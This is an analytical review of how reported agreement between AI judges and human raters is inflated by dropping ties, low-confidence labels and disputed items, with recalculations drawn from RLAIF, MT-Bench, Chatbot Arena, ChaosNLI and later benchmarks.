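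The third row of the table supports the same conclusion. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of human harmlessness labels predicted new ones correctly only 72.1% of the time, exactly the AI judge's score. This suggests that much of the difficulty with harmlessness comes from the labels. On helpfulness, the AI judge scored seven points below the model trained on human labels, so the judge may have been weaker on that task. If the held-out summary labels were also mostly ones that raters were confident about, the 79.3% would be inflated too, and the comparison between tasks would mean less. Isolating the filter's effect would require testing the same judge on the same task with both kinds of label.

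### What the human figure covers

Lee and colleagues take the 73–77% from Stiennon and colleagues, who report several agreement rates for different people and pairs of summaries. In their main text, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both rates come from pairs in which the same small 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used that subset because it had the most labels from researchers. They did not take confidence into account, but they did leave out pairs on which either person was indifferent, which is a mild version of removing ties.

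| People compared | Pairs covered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and researcher | Both summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 77% |
| Two researchers | Same | 73% |
| Labeler and researcher | Whole training set | 73% |
| Two labelers | Whole training set | 72% |
| Majority of three labelers, and researcher | Training pairs with enough labels | 77% |
| Labeler and researcher | Labeler's confident choices | About 80%, by design |
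| Two labelers | Both summaries from the best model | 60% |

The human figure therefore includes choices that raters were unsure about, while the AI figure covers only those they were sure about. The closest comparable human figure is the 80% in the second-last row. Stiennon and colleagues gave each labeler a personal confidence threshold, chosen so that labels above it would be expected to match the researchers' choices 80% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues used the same cut-off for every rater, and if their filter was stricter, people might agree on more than 80% of the pairs it kept. Compared with 80%, the judge's 78% is slightly below the human figure instead of slightly above it.

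That change is small, and Lee and colleagues' description of the judge, that it "performs well in absolute terms", would still hold. The comparison is also fair in one respect. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair, so the judge didn't have the advantage of being scored against a majority vote while people were scored against individuals.

On the full set, the judge's agreement with labelers might fall to about 71%, close to the 72% between two labelers. This rough estimate assumes that the judge would lose the same seven points as people, whose agreement with researchers fell from about 80% on confident labels to 73% on all labels. The judge could lose more or less than that. But because about three-quarters of the data was removed, a gap of only ten points between the kept and removed pairs would make the reported figure seven or eight points higher than the figure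 for the full set.

The last row of the table uses no confidence filter. When both summaries came from OpenAI's best model, two labelers agreed on 60% of pairs (±6 points), compared with 69% to 71% for summaries from the weaker supervised models. Agreement between OpenAI's largest reward model and labelers also fell, from about 70% to 62%. Better models write summaries that are harder to tell apart, so agreement measured on an older model's summaries will probably be too high for its successor's.

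### Training on the pairs left out of the check

Lee and colleagues applied the confidence filter only when checking the judge. They then had the judge label the full training set, regardless of human confidence, and trained the reward model on all of it. By the estimate above, most of those training pairs were of a kind for which nobody had reported the judge's accuracy.

The AI labels did carry some information about the judge's uncertainty. The reward model learned from the probabilities, so a label of 0.6 to 0.4 moved it less toward the preferred summary than a label of 0.99 to 0.01 did. This helps only if the judge has low confidence on the pairs it gets wrong.

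There was a reasonable purpose behind the filter. Lee and colleagues were using the check to choose between prompts, and they were following Stiennon and colleagues, who filtered their validation set to choose between reward models. Suppose a share *e* of human labels are wrong at random, and a judge picks the truly better summary with probability *a*. Then

expected agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

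If 20% of labels are wrong, a real five-point advantage for one prompt appears as three points, so removing unreliable labels makes the better prompt easier to identify. But the filtered number becomes a problem when it is also used to measure how good the judge is.

The filtered check picked the better of two prompts in the one case where Lee and colleagues trained a summarising model on labels from each. A short prompt scored 76.1% on the check, and a detailed one with written reasoning scored 78.0%. Human raters preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The reward models' accuracy ranked the prompts in the opposite order, at 77.9% for the short one and 74.2% for the detailed one. With only two prompts compared, the filtered check's correct pick could be luck.

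The study's best defence is that its main conclusion doesn't depend on the 78%. People ranked summaries from the finished models, with no ties allowed. They preferred the model trained on AI feedback to a baseline trained on neither kind of feedback 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback to the same baseline 73% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference. When the two models were compared directly, each won half the time. Both tended to write longer summaries than the baseline, which raters seem to like. The two models were still close after a correction for length, which lowered their win rates against the baseline to 59% for AI feedback and 61% for human feedback, and the AI-feedback model's win rate against the human-feedback model to 47%.

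The conversation results support this defence, because training worked there despite lower agreement. On helpfulness, the model trained on AI feedback beat the baseline 63% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback beat it 64% of the time. On harmlessness, raters judged 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback, compared with 64% for the baseline. An AI judge that matches people on only about 70% of pairs can evidently still produce useful training labels, perhaps because a reward model averages over thousands of labels and many of the errors cancel out.

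These results don't show how well the judge did on the pairs that the filter removed. A model trained on the judge's labels can improve overall even if the labels on close pairs didn't help or made it slightly worse. Anyone who wants to use the judge for individual verdicts, where errors don't average out, still needs to know how often it agreed with human raters on the removed pairs.

These results come from 2023 models. Agreement rose with model size, from 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 to 73.8% and 78.0% for the larger ones, so a current model would probably do better on the same pairs.

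### Datasets that still drop disputed labels

Researchers still remove disputed items from preference data, including the data they use to test reward models and judges. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images, audio and video as well as text, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on a preferred output, and another 23% because the criteria for judging were too vague or too specific. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. If that figure covers only the samples that were kept, the filtering is part of the reason it is that high.

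*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, excluded both easy and hard comparisons. Pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 were dropped as too easy. Annotators then checked the labels, discussed their disagreements, and discarded any pair they still couldn't agree on, because each report might have its own strengths. Agreement between annotators rose from 63% before the discussion to about 85% after it. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of pairs when working alone, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% when they discussed the pairs. A judge scored against labels that people reached by discussion therefore also needs a human baseline from before the discussion, or it isn't clear whom the judge is being compared with.

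Reviewers can settle disputed items instead of dropping them. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise and avoid risky actions, three people labelled each of 251 items and reviewers settled the unresolved ones. *AURA-Eval* dropped only eight items, so leaving them out can't change an agreement rate by much more than three percentage points. The annotators had been unanimous on 165 of the remaining 243 items, so keeping only unanimous items would have removed nearly a third of the 243.

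Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, built pairs of agent transcripts with a known winner to test AI judges. For each pair, they told an agent to behave well in one run and less well in another, for example warmly and then coldly, and labelled the first run the better one. They kept a pair only if two small AI judges both preferred the intended winner. To measure the effect of this filter, they had three people judge each of 150 pairs from before it was applied. The intended label matched the human majority on 73.3% of all 150 pairs and on 84.6% of the 104 that passed the filter.

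That eleven-point rise seems to come mainly from removing runs in which the agent hadn't behaved as instructed, so that the label was wrong, rather than from dropping hard cases. The figures imply that the label matched the human majority on 22 of the 46 discarded pairs, no better than chance. If people had found those pairs difficult, removing them should have raised average confidence noticeably, but it rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

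The filter may still have inflated some judges' scores. On those 22 discarded pairs, the label matched the human majority, and at least one of the small AI judges got the pair wrong. Discarding them removes examples that similar judges would get wrong, even though the dataset is meant to test judges. Chang and colleagues flag a related problem, that three of the 25 models they tested had also helped to make the data.

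A confidence filter also has little effect if few people are unsure. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They agreed 97.0% of the time when both gave the top score, and 66.7% of the time when the judge was certain but the person had low confidence. However, the unsure answers were uncommon. If they made up 5% of the sample, dropping them would raise the overall agreement rate by about 1.5 points. When the judge's own confidence was 2 or 3, agreement was close to chance however sure the person was, so filtering on human confidence alone would have missed those failures.

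Outsiders can seldom calculate how much leaving out hard cases inflates reported agreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports finding few preference datasets that keep each annotator's label. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, includes only combined scores, so the published version doesn't show which items its annotators disagreed on.

### Whether uncertain labels are mistakes

A confidence filter is easiest to justify if unsure raters are just guessing. Some labels are unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which the same person scored the identical reply to the identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart on different occasions. No judge can match both scores. But the search was designed to find inconsistencies, so the 44 cases don't show how common such labels are.

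Other disagreements happen for a reason. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother there to help. One summary covered most of the post but included a false claim that the writer was having doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but covered only the writer's fear of crying and offending the future mother-in-law. Four labelers preferred the first and three the second, because they differed over whether accuracy or coverage mattered more.

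Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most arose from causes such as vague requests or differences in taste about style, rather than from careless errors. Standard reward models and AI judges didn't account for such splits. Filtering out a split that reflects taste discards information about what people want. But such an item may have no correct verdict for a judge to find, which is a reason to filter it, and Zhang and colleagues developed ways to detect divisive items and reduce their influence on evaluations. A middle course is to remove only labels that can't be right. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) dropped logical contradictions but kept cases where, for example, one annotator called the weaker reply "normal" and another called it "bad". Its reward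 model learns a spread of possible scores instead of a single number.

Training experiments test more directly whether low-confidence labels are random guesses, since random guesses shouldn't improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the workers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

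Gooding and Mansoor used the same summaries to train four reward models, each on 2,000 pairs chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a spread of agreement levels, or at random. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the one trained only on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. However, the high-agreement model's scores correlated 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. The spread model did better on coherence (0.54 compared with 0.35) and relevance (0.74 compared with 0.51). Some of this may be chance, because the random sample had a similar mix of agreement levels to the spread, yet the model trained on it scored 0.69 on consistency. Still, the low-agreement pairs seem to contain a good deal of noise but also something worth learning, which a check restricted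 to confident labels would not test.

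## Chatbot comparisons with the ties removed

When two chatbot answers seem equally good, a rater can often declare a tie instead of making a choice they are unsure of. The best-known agreement figure for AI judges excludes those ties. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people on over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. When ties were counted, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66%.

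### Counting the votes in two ways

Most of the evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a language model not trained as an assistant. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. A further sample of 3,000 votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

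GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If it picked the same answer both times, that answer won. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie. They calculated agreement in two ways. The first counted every vote, and the judge and the person agreed if they chose the same winner or if both votes were ties. The second counted only the votes where both chose a winner.

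| Who is compared (opening questions) | Every vote | Only votes where both name a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| GPT-4 scoring each answer separately, and a person | 60% of 1,280 | 85% of 739 |
| Two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |

On the follow-up questions, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 66% to 85%, and people's agreement with one another rose from 67% to 82%.

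Some hard cases had probably been dropped before either count was made. The instructions asked labelers to use the tie button sparingly and let them skip up to five questions if they weren't confident.

### What the filter removed

GPT-4 and the labelers agreed on about 32% of the 484 removed votes. They agreed on about 886 of all 1,343 votes and about 730 of the 859 that were kept, which leaves about 156 agreements among the removed votes. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 35%.

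A vote drops out only if at least one judge calls a tie. So the 156 agreements that drop out are all cases where both judges called a tie, and every case where they picked opposite winners stays in.

| GPT-4 and the person | Votes (approximate) | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Named the same winner | 730 | 54% |
| Both called a tie | 156 | 12% |
| One named a winner, the other called a tie | 328 | 24% |
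| Named opposite winners | 129 | 10% |

GPT-4 and the labelers chose opposite winners on only 10% of all votes. The filter kept all of these votes but removed the 24% on which only one side found a difference. These mismatches may largely cancel out for a developer ranking twenty chatbots over thousands of questions. They matter more to someone testing whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one, because there may be no difference between the two.

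Part of the rise from 66% to 85% is arithmetic, because removing ties raises chance agreement from a third to a half. Correcting for that gives

- with ties: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49
- without ties: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Most of the rise therefore remains after correcting for chance. Assuming that guessers use all three options equally makes little difference to this result. Ties made up about 24% of verdicts, averaged over GPT-4 and the labelers, which puts chance agreement at 35% and the corrected figure at 0.48. One could also count a tie against a win as only half a disagreement, which would put agreement over all the votes at 78%, or about 0.54 after correcting for chance.

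Someone who uses GPT-4 to judge new answers needs to know how often a person would name the same winner when GPT-4 names one. Neither 66% nor 85% quite measures this, because the user can set aside GPT-4's ties but can't know which pairs a person would have called tied. If GPT-4 and the labelers called ties equally often, the figure was about 71%. The published counts allow anything from 62% to 85%, depending on which side called the unmatched ties.

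### Weaker judges drop more votes

On the Chatbot Arena votes, Zheng and colleagues compared three judges. The last column of the table is a calculation from their counts.

| Judge | Agreement, every vote | Agreement, both name a winner | Share of votes kept | Agreement on removed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% | 24% |

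When every vote is counted, GPT-4 leads the other two judges by ten or eleven points. Removing ties cuts that lead to three or four points and puts Claude ahead of GPT-3.5. The three judges did about equally well on the votes they kept and about equally badly on the votes they dropped. They differed in how many votes they dropped, which the filtered figure leaves out.

The swap test explains much of this. In a deliberately hard trial, where GPT-3.5 wrote both answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for the first version of Claude. When a judge's choice depends on the order, the swap test records the unreliable verdict as a tie, and the filter then removes it. Zheng and colleagues noticed the pattern, writing that GPT-4 was "more affirmative" than the others, and they printed the number of votes under every percentage.

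Leaving out ties also raised the score of Vicuna-13B, a small open model they trained on 20,000 Arena votes. It scored 85.5% without ties, almost level with GPT-4's 87%, and they concluded that it had strong potential as a cheap replacement. With ties counted, it scored 56.8%, seven points behind GPT-4.

Tie rates can differ far more than this. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people comparing arguments called a tie 14% to 18% of the time, depending on the aspect of quality. One small model, Mistral-7B, called ties on up to 92% of comparisons when it reasoned step by step. At that rate, removing ties would leave at most 8% of the comparisons for assessing the model. Larger models called fewer ties.

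### The same filter applied to people

The best defence of the 2023 result is that the human baseline went through the same filter. On opening questions, people agreed with one another on 63% of votes with ties and 81% without, and GPT-4 agreed with them slightly more often in both cases. On follow-up questions, GPT-4 was one percentage point behind with ties and three ahead without. Two people agreed on roughly 27% of the votes that the filter removed, no better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also gets no advantage from majority voting, because each figure is the chance of matching one randomly chosen person.

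With the ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the rate of agreement was not "over 80%" across all comparisons.

The filter does flatter GPT-4 in one further comparison. Zheng and colleagues calculated how often the majority verdict on a question matched an individual voter, which they treat as the upper limit for any judge. The limit was 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 was therefore 15 points below it with ties and only five points below it without. (The limit is somewhat generous, because each person's own vote helps to form the majority.)

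Some of the disagreement may have come from labelers' mistakes. When a labeler's choice differed from GPT-4's, the website showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Labelers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was right, because a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong answer, and labelers who had agreed with GPT-4 saw no argument for the other side.

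### Close models and distant ones

Even the 85% is an average over very different comparisons. Zheng and colleagues plotted agreement for each pair of models against the gap in their win rates, using only votes without ties. Agreement rose from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. Several of the 15 pairs among the six models matched a strong assistant against LLaMA-13B, which people seldom preferred to any other model. The same judge would have had a lower average on a test set with fewer lopsided pairs.

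The tie filter makes the mix of comparisons even easier, because it removes far more votes from closely matched pairs of models than from unevenly matched ones. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude, two models of similar quality, its verdict failed to hold in about a third of the swap tests. When it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, that happened about 1% of the time.

A wide gap in quality between the two items in a pair can raise a judge's agreement rate without improving its standing relative to people, because people also find such pairs easier. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared an AI judge with individual human raters on which of two arguments was more persuasive. When the gap was wide, the judge's standing fell slightly because the human raters were more consistent.

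### Outliers in rankings of whole systems

Researchers in machine translation had run into the same problem before anyone used chatbots as judges. They rely on automatic metrics, programs that score a translation, and they check a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings across many translation systems. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the metrics in a 2019 competition. They looked for outlier systems, whose human ratings were far from everyone else's. Their rule measures how far a system is from the median and divides by the typical distance:

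robust score = (rating − median rating) / (1.483 × median distance from the median).

They removed any system whose robust score was above 2.5 or below −2.5.

For English to German, this removed two of 22 systems. The correlation for BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, dropped from 0.97 to 0.81. For YiSi-2, which compares the translation directly with the source text, it dropped from a published 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2 had correctly given one terrible system a low score, but its scores had no relation to quality among the remaining 20.

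Removing outliers doesn't always lower a metric's correlation with human judgments, because these easy items inflate it only when the metric gets them right. For Lithuanian to English, BLEU's correlation barely changed (0.96 to 0.97). For Gujarati to English, it rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because BLEU had rated the outlier too highly. Mathur and colleagues warn that in such a case, reporting only the figure without outliers would hide a real error.

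*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) used Kendall's tau to compare how metrics and human raters rank pairs of summarization systems. When there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked in opposite ways. On one dataset, the metric BERTScore had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs, but 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores, which are the comparisons people most want to make. If there were no ties, BERTScore ranked 89% of all pairs and 71% of the close pairs the same way as the human raters, which is similar to GPT-4's range on chatbots.

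ROUGE, the most popular summarization metric, did worse. Newly published systems typically beat old ones by about half a ROUGE point, so Deutsch and his co-authors looked at pairs of systems separated by no more than that. On two datasets, tau fell from 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs to 0.08 and 0.0, which is close to chance.

Deutsch and colleagues caution that there are few close pairs to test (a fifth of all pairs is just 24 on the dataset used for BERTScore) and that the human ratings may not be precise enough to show which of two similar systems is better. A metric can't be expected to match a human ranking that is mostly noise. Noise in the human judgments may also be lowering the 70% agreement on closely matched chatbots.

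One way to stop a weak judge from benefiting is to give it no credit for pairs it can't separate, instead of dropping them. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, did this when they introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with an AI judge. They compared its ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's. For each pair of models,

- the benchmark scores 1 if it and the Arena both confidently separate the two models and put them in the same order
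- it scores −1 if they put them in opposite orders
- it scores 0 if either can't separate them.

The average is called confidence agreement. The usual rank correlation between MT-Bench and the Arena was 89.9%, but their confidence agreement was 26.6% because MT-Bench could confidently separate only 22.6% of the pairs.

Arena-Hard scored 90.9%, but that figure seems to involve a filter of its own. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, and only separated pairs can score 1, so an average over all pairs couldn't exceed 87.4%. Li and colleagues most likely left out the roughly 14% of pairs that the Arena itself couldn't separate. That would be defensible, since those pairs have no clear human ranking to match. Counting them as zeros would lower Arena-Hard's score to about 78%. In a different comparison, *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) gives Arena-Hard 75.5%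 on the same kind of measure.

### What a tie means

Ties are not always the hard cases, and people and AI judges call them for different reasons. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena votes, in which 30% to 40% were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If someone asks for the capital of France and both chatbots say Paris, for example, the voter has little reason to prefer either answer. The gap between the two chatbots in the rankings had little effect on the chance of a draw.

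There is a good case for leaving ties out when building a leaderboard. Tang and colleagues found that rating systems predicted later votes 0.5% to 3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored ties instead of using them to move the two chatbots' ratings closer together.

However, a "tie" in the 2023 Arena data can also mean that the voter thought both answers were bad, and these votes may be the most important in the set for oversight. An AI judge that picks a winner between two bad answers has missed the voter's objection, and removing ties leaves that error out of the reported agreement.

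An AI judge's tie can be a side effect of its scoring scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave identical scores to 67% of pairs. When it compared the answers side by side, it tied on only 3.9% and was right about 81% of the time. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied although the reference labels favored one answer, the side-by-side comparison was still right 78.5% of the time. Those pairs were barely harder than the rest, so dropping them would not make the remaining pairs much easier, but it would hide how often the separate scores tied.

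### Ties in recent studies

Some newer studies offer no tie option, so there are no ties to drop. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had users compare two complete analyses of their own data and pick one. With only two possible verdicts, chance agreement is higher, so 66% agreement would come to 0.32 after correcting for chance, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4's 66% in 2023. Three AI judges also voted on 500 of the pairs. Users favoured reports with more figures and pages more often than the judges did, while the judges favoured analyses with more tool use and validation.

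Agreement can also be lower when the judge rarely calls ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. When GPT-4.1 and the voter both named a winner, they agreed 2,298 times and disagreed 1,102 times. That is 68% agreement, compared with 87% for the older GPT-4. The questions and chatbots were different, so the two figures don't show that judges got worse. But GPT-4.1 saw each pair in only one random order, so a verdict that would have changed with the order reversed still counted as a win rather than a tie.

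Other studies keep ties and report more than one figure. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and AI judges compared research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same verdict as a person 64% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 65% of the time. They avoided naming the opposite winner 90% and 93% of the time, respectively. Two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they also avoided naming opposite winners 90% of the time. By the calculation above, GPT-4 avoided naming the opposite winner about 90% of the time on MT-Bench.

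Avoiding contradiction is an easy standard, though, because a judge that always calls a tie never contradicts anyone. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) counted any tie as agreement between two AI judges, which raised their agreement from 31–77% to 87–99%. That increase is larger than the change from dropping ties in any of the 2023 chatbot results.

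Counting ties as ordinary verdicts still leaves problems. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot replies, does this and notes that large differences in how often judges call ties affect both raw and chance-corrected agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) allows that a tie can be the right verdict, but it includes pairs in which both answers are correct and one has more complete reasoning, so a judge that calls a tie on those pairs has missed a real difference.

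On MT-Bench, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that newer judges matched people at rates closer to the original figure that included ties than to the one that excluded them. Qwen 3 reached 72%, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both 67%. People reached 83%, but their lead over Qwen 3 looks narrower on Krippendorff's alpha, where they scored 0.48 and Qwen 3 scored 0.43. The 83% is close to the 2023 figures for how often individuals agreed with the majority, so people may have had an easier target than the AI judges did.

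*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, still cites "over 80%" as the agreement that strong judges reached on general chat tasks, without mentioning that ties were removed. Its own judges score each response separately. In the closest result from 2023, GPT-4 scored answers the same way and agreed with people on 60% of votes when ties were counted.

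## Judges scored separately where humans agree and where they split

Dropping ties or unsure labels removes items that people would probably disagree about. Researchers who collect several labels per item can measure that disagreement directly, so they can keep every item and calculate a judge's agreement separately for those where the raters were unanimous and those where they split.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, scored language models separately by level of human agreement before AI judges were common. In their main task, a reader sees a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, including some from a related task, and called the dataset ChaosNLI. The language models of the time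 matched the majority label on about 90% of the items with the most human agreement and about 50% of those with the least.

Many of the items came from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, with five labels per item. Nie and colleagues chose the ones where only three of the five people had agreed. With 100 new labels per item, the majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For instance, three of the original five people had accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench was listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 said they couldn't tell from the context. Other items stayed split, such as whether someone gliding under a huge parachute was "falling to safety", which divided people 50–50.

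### Agreement in each group

Elangovan and colleagues sorted about 10,000 MNLI items by how each item's five original labels had split. They had the judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, label each item 20 times and took its most common answer as its verdict.

| How the five people voted | Share of items | Judge matches the majority | People in the majority | Judge's alpha with the majority | People's alpha with one another |
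|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 82% | 88% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 89% | 100% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 78% | 80% | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Three of five agreed | 16% | 61% | 60% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Keeping only the unanimous items would remove 42% of the data and raise the judge's agreement rate from 82% to 89%. Dropping only the closest votes would raise it to about 86%. On SNLI, keeping only the unanimous items would raise the rate less, from 76% to 80%, because the judge did nearly as well when one person dissented (76%).

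When only unanimous items are kept, people's score rises more than the judge's. The judge is six points behind the share of people in the majority over all items, and 11 points behind on unanimous items. Filtering both scores therefore raises the judge's score but makes it look worse by comparison. If only the judge's score is filtered, the judge looks better by comparison, because its 89% on unanimous items seems level with people's 88% on all items. Lee and colleagues compared AI and human agreement on summaries in this way.

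Comparisons between datasets can also mislead when one has more hard cases than the other. Elangovan and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, on two yes-or-no tasks with three raters each. It matched the majority 97% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, and 87% of the time on whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. The raters had been unanimous on 97% of the chatbot replies but only 66% of the summaries. On unanimous items alone, the model scored 97% and 94%, which narrows the gap from ten points to three.

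In conversations, too, AI judges match human labels more often when more of the human raters agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people rated each of some 30,000 possible next turns in a dialogue. A judge that answered yes or no matched the most common label about 76% of the time when only two of the five had chosen it, 80% when three or four had, and 93% when all five had. For a judge that used a five-point scale, the corresponding figures were 34%, 38% and 63%. Only about a quarter of the items had unanimous labels, so keeping just those would have discarded most of the data.

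Some judges do worse on the clear cases. Elangovan and colleagues also re-examined some of the MT-Bench votes behind GPT-4's 66% and 85% agreement figures. When GPT-4 compared Claude with GPT-3.5, it matched the majority on 57% of the 14 unanimous comparisons and 76% of the 21 contested ones. Those samples are tiny, and for other pairs of chatbots GPT-4 did better on the unanimous comparisons. The same thing happened on a larger dataset, DICES, in which at least 100 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. Llama-3-70B matched the majority on 34% of the conversations where at least 80% of people agreed, and 43% of those where fewer than 60% did. Keeping only the clear conversations would have lowered its agreement rate from 39% to 34%. That is close to the rate expected from guessing among the three possible answers, so the judge may have been applying a different standard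 from the raters.

### Ahead of people on contested items

In the MNLI table, Sonnet's alpha is 0.17 below the human alpha on unanimous items and 0.33 above it on the closest votes. Over all items it is 0.02 above, but Elangovan and colleagues argue that this apparent parity with people is largely an illusion produced by noisy labels. They reason that if the judge really approximated the majority, its shortfall should disappear where the majority is clearest, but the shortfall is largest there.

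They illustrated the point with a simulation in which two imaginary people label each item 0 or 1 and a third labeller picks at random. When the two people disagree on an item, their agreement is zero, but the random label must match one of them. Let *u* be the share of items on which the people disagree. The people agree with each other on 1 − *u* of the items, and the random labeller agrees with each person on half of them, on average. The random labeller therefore has the higher agreement rate whenever *u* is above 50%, even though its labels carry no information about the items. With three possible labels, it agrees with each person a third of the time and has the higher rate when *u* is above two-thirds. As the people agree on more items, the random labeller falls behind.

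A matched human baseline, which compares one held-out person's label with the pooled label of the others, doesn't solve this for MNLI's closest votes. When five people split three to two, holding out one of the three leaves the other four tied, and holding out one of the two leaves a three-to-one vote against that person. If ties are settled by a coin toss, held-out people match the others 30% of the time, while a judge that chose among the three labels at random would match the majority 33% of the time. The people's score is low because these items were grouped by how much people disagreed on them, so it doesn't show that random guessing is better than human judgment.

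A fairer comparison needs people who had no part in the original vote, and ChaosNLI includes labels from such a group. Its 1,599 MNLI items are about 16% of the dataset, so they are almost certainly the same close-vote items that Elangovan and colleagues isolated. The new majority matched the original one on 68% of them. In a further check on 200 items, the majority of another 100 people matched the original on 66%. A judge that always gave the crowd's answer would therefore have scored in the high sixties. Sonnet scored somewhat lower, at 61%, and much of its lost score on these items was probably due to the original labels.

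The same objection applies, in reverse, to the unanimous items. People score 100% on them because the group includes only items on which everyone agreed. To check that their workers were paying attention, Nie and colleagues used very clear items, on which over 95% of 50 people had agreed. Even on those, individual workers averaged about 92% once they had settled in. This suggests that Sonnet's 89% on unanimous MNLI items trails a new annotator by much less than 11 points, though the exact gap is unknown because the items aren't the same.

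Holding the items fixed and changing only the labels gives better evidence that noisy labels make a model look better. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the best model, RoBERTa-large, matched 67% of the old three-of-five majority labels, and the fresh crowd matched 66%. Against the new majority labels from 100 people, RoBERTa-large scored 64% and the fresh crowd 86%. With the better labels, the model fell from level with a crowd of 100 people to 22 points behind. The crowd's figures come from a random 200 of the items, so they have a margin of error of several points. Nie and colleagues proposed comparing models with the full spread of human answers instead of a single label.

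### Comparing a judge with a held-out person

He and colleagues tried to separate a judge's real ability from these effects. They reanalysed three sets of ratings from software engineering, using the judge that had done best in each original study:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, with three raters each (judge: GPT-4-turbo)
- 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain a change to their code, with six raters each (judge: GPT-4)
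- 124 snippets of code rated for readability by nine students (judge: Mistral Large).

They divided the items in each set into three groups by how closely the raters agreed. In the most contested group of summaries, all three raters gave different scores. This group made up 3% to 12% of the summaries, depending on the criterion and the programming language. The most contested commit messages, 45% to 50% of the total, were those whose scores differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale.

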